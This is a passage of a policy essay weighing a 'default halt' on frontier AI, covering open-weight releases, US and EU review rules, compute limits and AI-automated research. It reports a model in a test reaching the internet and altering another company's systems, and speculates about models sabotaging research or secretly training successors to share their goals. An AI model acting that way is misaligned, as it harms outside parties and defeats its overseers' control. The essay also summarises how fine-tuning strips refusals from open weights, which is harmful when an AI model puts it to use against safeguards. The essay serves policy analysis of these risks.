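Publishing E could also weaken the safety case for a hosted model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. If the developer trained A and E by similar methods, its safety case for E should consider how people could use E to learn to attack A.

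### How much irreversibility adds

Suppose the developer releases two equally capable models, one hosted and one open-weight. Each month, a model with no known serious flaw has a 2% chance of being found to have one. The developer withdraws the hosted model a month after a flaw is found but can never withdraw the open one. These numbers are illustrative.

Over three years, there is a 52% chance that someone finds a flaw in each model (1 − 0.98^36). Exposure means the average number of months in which people can exploit a known flaw. For the hosted model, a 52% chance of one month's exposure averages 0.52 months. For the open model, the chance that a flaw is already known in month m is 1 − 0.98^m. Adding these chances over all 36 months gives an exposure of 10.7 months, about 21 times that of the hosted model.

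| Assumptions | Hosted (months) | Open-weight (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.52 | 10.7 | 21 |
| Monthly chance of a flaw is 0.5% | 0.17 | 3.1 | 19 |
| Monthly chance of a flaw is 5% | 0.84 | 20.0 | 24 |
| Withdrawal takes three months | 1.5 | 10.7 | 7 |
| Danger from the open model's flaw fades by 10% a month | 0.52 | 4.1 | 8 |
| Only the first year counts | 0.22 | 1.5 | 7 |

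The ratio depends mainly on how quickly the developer withdraws the hosted model and how long the open one stays dangerous, and barely on the chance of a flaw. To bring the open model's exposure down to 0.52 months, the developer would have to reduce that model's monthly chance of a flaw from 2% to about 0.08%, a factor of 25. That factor is one way to estimate how much stricter the standard for an open release should be.

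The danger might fade because defenders repair the systems that the flaw threatens, or because users switch to newer models. A halt would slow that switch by making newer models rarer, and an attacker who found the flaw useful would have no reason to switch.

The comparison is too favorable to the hosted model in some ways. It assumes that nobody steals the weights, that the developer notices the flaw as soon as it comes to light, and that somebody then acts. It also leaves out the alternatives attackers may have. If they could already do the same damage with D, exposure to E would add little.

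### OpenAI's worst-case study

The most direct evidence for an open-release safety case comes from Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, these OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing, who could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

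The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its general abilities. The safeguards built into the weights therefore would not have stopped an attacker who used this method, so the argument for release had to depend on what the model could do without them.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. OpenAI then compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In tests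 with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones, but the extra training made little difference. On simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack, every model tested scored zero without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

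OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either field. This is useful evidence about one model in August 2025, but the approach is less useful as a general method because it worked by showing that gpt-oss was too weak to be very dangerous. A stronger model could fail the same tests, and the study offers no way to make such a model safe to publish. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

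The study's tests were also limited for the model it did cover. The training dataset was fairly small, the software around the model was basic, and an attacker might get better results by training on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers did not test whether further training could help the model improve AI systems, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area. A default halt meant to address automated AI research would need that test for a model like E.

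OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from existing open models, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored about as well. If anything, this comparison overstated the added risk, since the researchers did not give the rival models the same dangerous training. But small increases can add up over successive releases, as the researchers acknowledge, just as repeated upgrades to one model can. If every release adds 10% to the existing risk, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, though each step looks small. A regulator should therefore set an absolute limit on risk as well as comparing each release with existing models.

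### Filtering the training data

If a model has never learned something dangerous, an attacker can't recover it just by removing refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents by discarding any that contained at least two terms from a list.

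The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted this attack, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive in open weights, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had about 10,000 times that budget. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They suggest that good training data might be the main obstacle, since the dangerous-knowledge dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over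 $200,000 to make, but a state or a rich criminal group could afford that.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. A second method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, partly fixed this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a long project in which the model has to combine many sources.

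It is also unclear whether the result applies to a model the size of E, or to other dangers. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about biology, and the models were far less capable than current ones. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training and saw no substantial effect, perhaps because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. Filtering seems less promising for cybersecurity, because knowledge of how to attack a system overlaps heavily with knowledge of how to defend it.

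### What researchers still can't do

Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2026 and listed 16 open technical problems. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. For most other models, developers did not mention tampering tests in their technical reports. Most research on tampering has studied fine-tuning, but attackers can also merge models, compress them or edit their weights directly, and a defence against one method may fail against another. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps.

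The survey suggests that a regulator could not yet rely on durable safeguards, though it includes no new experiments and doesn't prove that such safeguards are impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

In December 2026, a developer could plausibly argue that a weak model would be unable to cause a catastrophe even after experts modified it. For a model with dangerous abilities, the developer would have to argue that the model's safeguards will last or that society can cope without them, and there is little evidence for either claim. A default halt would therefore allow many modest open releases and block the strongest ones until the science improved.

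Publishing in stages could provide some of the missing evidence. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last. The developer can stop between stages if something goes wrong. But in the illustrative comparison, six months of hosted use would reveal flaws in only about 11% of models, compared with 52% over three years. Customers of a hosted service also can't test the effects of modifying the weights, so the developer would have to give some outside testers the full model under strict security.

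### The case for openness

The argument over open models became a public fight in the summer of 2026. According to MacCarthy, some Trump administration officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association responded with a campaign that helped win open models their exemption from the new safety review.

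One strong argument for openness is that independent researchers can't fully check a model without access to its weights. A developer can limit what outsiders see through a hosted service, and some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. A halt that kept all strong models closed would leave regulators more dependent on the companies they regulate.

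The usual reply is that developers can give vetted researchers access without publishing the weights. This preserves much of the benefit if someone other than the developer chooses the researchers. It works less well for people nobody has thought to vet, such as a student with an unusual idea or a researcher at a university in a poorer country.

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or power company can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to its systems and keep confidential data on site. It can also keep using the model if a supplier fails or a government cuts off access, as happened to users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But attackers get the same model, and they may need to find only one weakness while defenders have to repair many. Tse and colleagues think the balance depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain access. Giving defenders a hosted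 version several months before publication would help them but would not determine who benefits in the long run.

Open models also promote competition. A small company can build on E without paying hundreds of millions of dollars to train a rival, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it when large developers see no profit in doing so. This argument is stronger under a halt, which would otherwise protect companies that already have powerful hosted models. But existing open models would remain available, and newcomers could build on new ones that passed review. A government worried about incumbents could also require them to offer hosted access on fair terms.

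The most fundamental argument for open weights is that if a few companies and governments control all the strongest models, they can decide who uses them and for what. The June order against Anthropic could not have cut users off from open weights. On this view, open models protect users because nobody can withdraw them, though this is also a danger.

One reply is that open release spreads power less widely than it appears to, because few people can afford the hardware for the largest models. Another is that courts, published standards and time limits can restrain a regulator without giving dangerous abilities to everyone, though these safeguards work only as well as the institutions that enforce them. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the model is and how much people trust the authorities to control it. The danger seems clearly more important if the model could help a novice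 cause a pandemic, but distrust of the authorities could reasonably decide the matter if it is slightly better than existing open models.

### Is it pointless to review open models?

Opponents of review also argue that testing an open model achieves nothing, because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests this as one probable reason for the exemption. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through distillation or the fine-tuning services developers sell, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

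His comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer can close its fine-tuning service or ban a customer. It would be better for reviewers to test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did. The government needs to know before publication what attackers will have, and this kind of review shows that.

MacCarthy's example from Meta is stronger. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from tests that the older one would need. If anything, the newer model needs more testing, because Meta could not recall the weights once they were published.

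### The American review framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is the basis for the US review. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

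Trump's AI executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the text explicitly rules this out. The government could not base a default halt on this order and would need a new law or some other legal authority.

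The White House presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the framework, reported that it covers only closed, proprietary American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, but companies and officials might disagree about what counts as state of the art. Because the review focuses on cyber abilities, it may also miss biological risks, even in closed models.

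These details come from people who saw or heard about the framework, which the White House had still not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Those developers are reportedly exempt, but they cannot read the exact terms of the exemption.

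According to Tech Brew, a more important reason for the exemption is that the administration wants American companies to publish more models and compete with China's. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration wants to build up American open-source AI and make it the world's preferred choice. That explains why the government would want more open releases, but not why it would skip testing them first.

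### The European rule

The European Union treats powerful open models more strictly. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers of open-source general-purpose models can be exempt from some of the AI Act's duties if they use a free licence, do not charge for the model, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that models with systemic risk do not qualify. At 5×10^24 FLOP, D is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it could be exempt. E is at five times that level and normally could not be.

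Some of the duties for models with systemic risk lose much of their value once the weights are published. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless when anyone can download them. Developers must also report serious incidents, but they may never hear about one involving someone else's copy. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice recognises this difficulty and emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

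The EU thus does not accept openness as an excuse, and a default halt needs the same principle. But the developer can publish E before anyone has accepted its risk assessment. If the Commission later finds the assessment inadequate, it can restrict the official release and fine the developer, but others will already have the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they have demonstrated its safety. A default halt would make this a legal requirement.

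### The incentive to publish

If the law requires review only for closed models, a developer can avoid review by publishing the weights. Its incentive to do so depends on how much the review might cost. Suppose the developer could earn $1 billion in a year by selling exclusive hosted access to E, or $200 million from hosting and support if it published the weights. A 30-day delay would cost it about $82 million of hosted income, so it would still keep E closed. The current American review therefore gives most leading developers only a weak reason to publish.

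A default halt with the same exemption would give developers a much stronger incentive to publish their models' weights. If E stayed closed, its developer might have to keep it off the market indefinitely, and the expected income would be $1 billion multiplied by the chance that the regulator accepts the developer's case. Publishing would pay better if that chance were below 20%. Developers whose models were hardest to prove safe would have the worst chances, so the exemption would encourage them to publish the weights of the most worrying models, which can't be undone.

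Reputation, fear of lawsuits and reluctance to help rivals would hold some developers back from releasing weights. Companies that earn their money from other businesses, such as advertising or chips, have less to lose. Meta was publishing model weights years before the framework existed, so its plan for Muse Spark 1.2 is not evidence that it wanted to avoid review. But a law should not depend on every developer having motives other than avoiding review.

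The rule should require an accepted safety case for any release and a separate, stricter one for publishing weights. These requirements should also apply to existing hosted and internal models. Otherwise, a developer with an exemption to keep serving a hosted model could publish its weights the day after the rule took effect, and the regulator would permanently lose the ability to withdraw it. An exemption for an existing model should cover only the form of access the model had on the cut-off date.

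## Whether the gaps defeat the purpose of the halt

Even the best-written default halt would leave coverage gaps, which are models, activities or actors that can cause the harm the rule targets but that it does not cover. People would keep running private copies of Model D, customers might keep using Model A under an exemption, and developers in other countries could continue training. An opponent could conclude that the halt would be expensive for those who obeyed it and do little to reduce the danger.

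### The hollowing argument

That conclusion rests on three premises:

- Models outside the rule can already cause the harm it targets.
- Those models can keep improving.
- Users and developers will move to them when the rule makes other models harder to get or build.

If all three premises hold, the halt is very burdensome and prevents little. But those premises support extending the halt to more models as much as they support dropping it. The gaps also make the halt less burdensome. If customers can keep using A, they lose only the better models they would have had later.

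How well the premises hold depends on the harm. In misuse, people deliberately use a model to do damage. In loss of control, AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them, and people cannot stop the systems. In the extreme case, this would leave humanity permanently disempowered.

### Existing models and misuse

An attacker needs only one model that is good enough, and open models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation. Opponents are right that the halt comes too late to prevent attacks these models make feasible. It can still prevent attacks that need a stronger model, such as one that could guide a novice through work that now takes an expert.

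Existing models can also become somewhat more useful to attackers without a large training run, because people build better tools around them. Attackers can switch models easily because they have no contracts or staff training to lose, so they will use whichever capable model has the weakest controls. Switching by ordinary customers matters much less for misuse. A hospital that switches from A to D doesn't become an attacker, although it loses the monitoring that A's developer provided.

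So all three premises are at least partly true for misuse. They justify modest expectations of what a halt can do about existing dangers, and they strengthen the case for defences such as faster software repairs.

### Existing models and loss of control

For loss of control, the premise that existing models can already cause the harm is much weaker. METR had access to private data when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The July break-ins at OpenAI were a real but limited loss of control, because the company could still switch the models off.

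The greater danger is what existing models might help to build, so the premise about improvement matters most here. A laboratory that moved its chips to an uncovered training run might also bring superintelligence closer, whereas a million customers switching from A to D would not.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains unusually direct evidence that computing power shifts to other models when work on one is restricted. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

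This was one week at one company, and researchers may have had other work waiting. But it suggests that if a rule restricted only the newest models, companies would shift chips to training older ones, including exempt ones. The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause would rule out most of these alternatives, because it leaves no chips for training of any kind.

### Fixed and growing gaps

A gap stays the same size if the uncovered model doesn't change, as with an unmodified copy of D on a private computer. It grows if someone upgrades the model or uses it to build successors, or if a developer the halt doesn't cover keeps training new models.

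The difference greatly affects how much a halt achieves. Suppose existing models carry a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, and continued development would add two percentage points each year. The yearly risk would be 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 27%.

| What happens to uncovered models | Yearly risk over five years | Total risk | Share of risk the halt removes |
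|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2% rising to 10% | 27% | None |
| Halt with a fixed gap | 2% throughout | 10% | 64% |
| Halt with a gap that grows at half the old rate | 2% rising to 6% | 19% | 31% |
| Halt with a gap that grows at the old rate | 2% rising to 10% | 27% | None |

If the gap stays fixed, the halt removes nearly two-thirds of the total risk, even though uncovered models cause all the risk that remains. The survival of dangerous models therefore doesn't prove that a halt is useless. An opponent has to show that the gap grows almost as fast as the frontier would have advanced without the halt.

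If exempt models stay unchanged, the gap they leave may also shrink as defenders repair the weaknesses those models can exploit. Limits on upgrades can keep further training from widening the gap. It is harder to stop existing models from doing AI research, keep up with better training methods, or restrain developers the rule doesn't cover.

### AI research by existing models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point when an AI system can design and develop its successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But both Anthropic and OpenAI now rely heavily on existing models for research.

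Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, by Anthropic's own measurement, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part. About 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

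By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. OpenAI also says it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

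*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, which show the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The tasks that agents do badly can hold up the rest of the work, so automating a large share of tasks doesn't increase speed by an equally large amount.

The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, these figures mean that without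 AI help Anthropic would move at about 1.2 times its old pace, or about 40% slower than with it.

Both numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Still, it would be hard to argue that existing models have no effect on the speed of AI research.

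A halt would block the training needed to turn research into a more capable model, but existing models could keep finding better methods, writing better tools and preparing data. If research continued at half speed during a 12-month halt, developers would have about six months' worth of unused ideas when it ended. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry that computing power built up during an international agreement could make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed.

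This is why Scher and colleagues would require controls on inference once models could substantially automate AI development. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an early version of their treaty, Scher (2025) explained how much harder such automation would make inspection. He estimated that the top AI companies have 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that inspectors might need to track a wider group of perhaps 100,000 people. Inspectors can interview people and rely on whistleblowers, but if AIs do most of the research, inspectors must find out whether anyone is running a model to work on AI development. Anthropic's 30,000 agents show how quickly a plan based on watching people can become outdated, although the agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers.

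### Letting only older models do AI research

One option from the AI Futures Project would control this use by allowing only models at least nine months old in AI research. Outside customers could use a new model immediately, so the public would see what it could do before it was used to build the next one. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up research very much have little reason to object, since the rule would barely slow research if they are right.

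Recent figures suggest that nine months is a meaningful delay. In August 2026, the rule would have limited Anthropic to models that finished training by November 2025. That November, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research sessions 51% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By April 2026, the rate was 64%. This comparison may exaggerate the rule's effect, because staff could use newer tools with an old model.

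The rule was designed for a world in which training continues, and it would work badly under a full halt. If the developer finished Model B, its internal model, the day before the cut-off, its staff could use B for AI research nine months later, and staff at every other company could do the same with their own existing models. A default-halt law should therefore permanently fix the eligibility date at nine months before the cut-off. The AI Futures Project also mentions a fixed ceiling on capability, but thinks one country acting alone could sustain only a fairly high one. Such a ceiling would need reliable tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

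Auditors would also have to recognise AI research. An agent that speeds up a database might be helping a customer or a training run. Some of the tools for this exist already. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before carrying it out, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. But judging the purpose of a permitted action is harder than recognising a forbidden one. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it also plans to give independent evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Those evaluators could test whether outsiders can judge an action's purpose consistently.

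Such a rule would not bind a developer in another country. The leading open model is about three months behind the frontier, so a foreign developer could use research assistants about six months more advanced than companies that obeyed the rule could use.

### How better methods erode compute limits

A default-halt law that used training compute to decide which models it covered would gradually lose its effect as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, then after two years a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 9×10^24 FLOP to train today. That is nearly twice the compute used to train D.

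To prevent this, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 1.1×10^23 FLOP over the same two years. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring would also have to shrink from 16 H100 chips to fewer than two, so inspectors would be looking for individual workstations.

Threefold a year may be too low. MIRI writes that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend, but it gives no number. METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests faster progress, since its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If methods had been improving threefold a year and then began to improve twice as fast, they would improve ninefold a year, because two years of the old progress would fit into one. This conversion is rough because METR measured test performance, not efficiency. The table compares MIRI's figure with two faster rates chosen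 for illustration.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | Time until a 10^24 FLOP run matches Model A | Time on 16 H100s, after two years, to match a 10^24 FLOP run of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 4.2 years | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.6 years | 20 days |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 2 years | 7 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump of this size during a halt might give regulators little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would hardly matter.

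All these calculations assume that research continues at its usual pace. A halt would slow research by stopping large experiments, and the MIRI agreement would go further by restricting the research itself. A default-halt law that didn't restrict research should at least lower the compute limit every year, say by a factor of three, unless the regulator finds that methods have stopped improving.

### Copying a leader that has stopped

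A follower can catch up by distilling a better model, without repeating all of the leader's research. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distilling American frontier models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the leader halts, followers will soon have less to copy.

Distillation helps followers reach the frozen frontier but does much less to take them past it. Suppose a foreign developer is six months behind A. Since A is still in service, the developer can train on its answers and close much of the gap. After that, the developer can learn little more from A and has to make its own discoveries. B might be stronger, but the developer cannot query it and so cannot distil it.

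The design of the halt affects how quickly this happens. A halt that makes companies use all their chips to serve outside customers would give followers more answers to collect, probably at lower prices. Regulators could require companies to check the identity of bulk customers and watch for systematic copying.

Stealing a model is a more direct way to copy it. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state. If the United States raced ahead, China might therefore get each new model soon after it was finished. If companies instead used a pause to secure their models, the United States could even end up with a larger lead once development resumed.

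### How long it takes to catch up

A simple formula shows how long a halted leader would stay ahead:

**Months to parity = lag in months ÷ the follower's speed after the halt**

A follower that is six months behind catches up in six months if it keeps going at its pre-halt speed. If it slows to half that speed because it has less to copy, it needs 12 months.

| Lag before the halt | Full speed | Two-thirds speed | Half speed | One-third speed |
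|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that China would slow to between one-third and two-thirds of its former speed. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic and think China might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China is six months behind, that implies it would not slow down at all. The two groups may therefore disagree less about the size of the lead than about how much China depends on American progress. Neither has measured that dependence directly, and perhaps nobody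 can before a halt.

The formula assumes that the leader and the follower were improving at the same speed before the halt. If the leader had been improving twice as fast, a six-month lag would represent 12 months of the follower's work. The follower's speed may also change as it catches up. For example, it might cover the first four months of a six-month lag at full speed by copying and the last two at one-third speed, catching up after ten months.

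A government would probably want to resume before its lead was gone. To keep a two-month lead, it could halt for at most the lag minus two months, divided by the follower's speed. With a six-month lag and a follower at half speed, that is eight months. The government should also allow for error in its estimate of the lag. If China continued at two-thirds speed, an eight-month lead would last a year, but a four-month lead would last only six months.

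Open-weight models are catching up faster than they used to. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Raschka's 2026 figure is 93 days, or about three months. A single figure isn't strictly comparable with a range across tasks, but it is well below even the low end of the older range. Both estimates leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier.

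If the developers of open models slowed to between one-third and two-thirds of their former speed, they would match today's best public models 4.5 to 9 months after the halt began. Defenders would have six weeks to six months more than the current lag gives them. The extra time would be useful, but it would not keep today's frontier abilities from attackers for long. The larger benefit would come later, because developers of open models would have no better closed models to follow.

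### Developers outside the rule

The opponent's strongest argument is that a national halt gives foreign developers a chance to take the lead. This gap grows over time, and no exemption or upgrade rule can close it. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore want a worldwide agreement backed by export controls and sanctions.

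The AI Futures Project still favours a national halt if no agreement is available. China might follow the American example because it also wants AI to be safe. If it didn't, the United States would still gain experience that could help with a later agreement, and could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. The group expects a national slowdown to provide at most a year or so of extra time, while an international one could provide years and potentially decades.

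These are good reasons for a temporary halt but not for an indefinite one. A country that promised to resume as soon as a rival came close would also need to know how close the rival was, and rivals have strong reasons to hide it. If the country overestimated the rival's progress, it would abandon the halt too early, and if it underestimated that progress, the rival could be first to build the systems the halt was meant to prevent, perhaps with less care.

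Domestic developers might also try to leave. The law could cover any training run controlled by a company that sells in the country, wherever the chips are, so a company would gain little by moving a data centre abroad. Stopping researchers from joining foreign companies would be much harder.

### When a partial halt works

A halt on new training does very little to prevent attacks with models that anyone can already download. For that purpose, governments would do better to repair vulnerable systems, control dangerous materials and act against the few most dangerous models on commercial hosts.

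A partial halt can do more to keep stronger abilities from attackers, but only if it covers new open-weight releases as well as hosted models and the main foreign developers of open models also slow down, whether by agreement or because they have less to copy. If those developers keep publishing better models at their old speed, attackers will get the same abilities with hardly any delay.

A partial halt looks most useful against loss of control, because the models it leaves in service are not the main danger. It can leave A with its customers and D on private computers and still work, provided that neither leads to a much more capable model. The law therefore has to limit upgrades, restrict the use of the best existing models for AI research, and lower its compute limit as methods improve. Without those provisions, a halt lasting several years would fail even if every country joined, because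 developers could eventually build a dangerous model without breaking the law.

During a national halt, companies also have to finish their safety work before followers catch up. Suppose they need ten months to secure their models and develop the evidence for a convincing safety case. If they start with a six-month lead and the follower moves at half speed, it would need 12 months to catch up, so the companies could resume with about one month's lead. If existing models helped the follower keep its full speed, it would catch up after six months, when the companies still had four months of safety work left.
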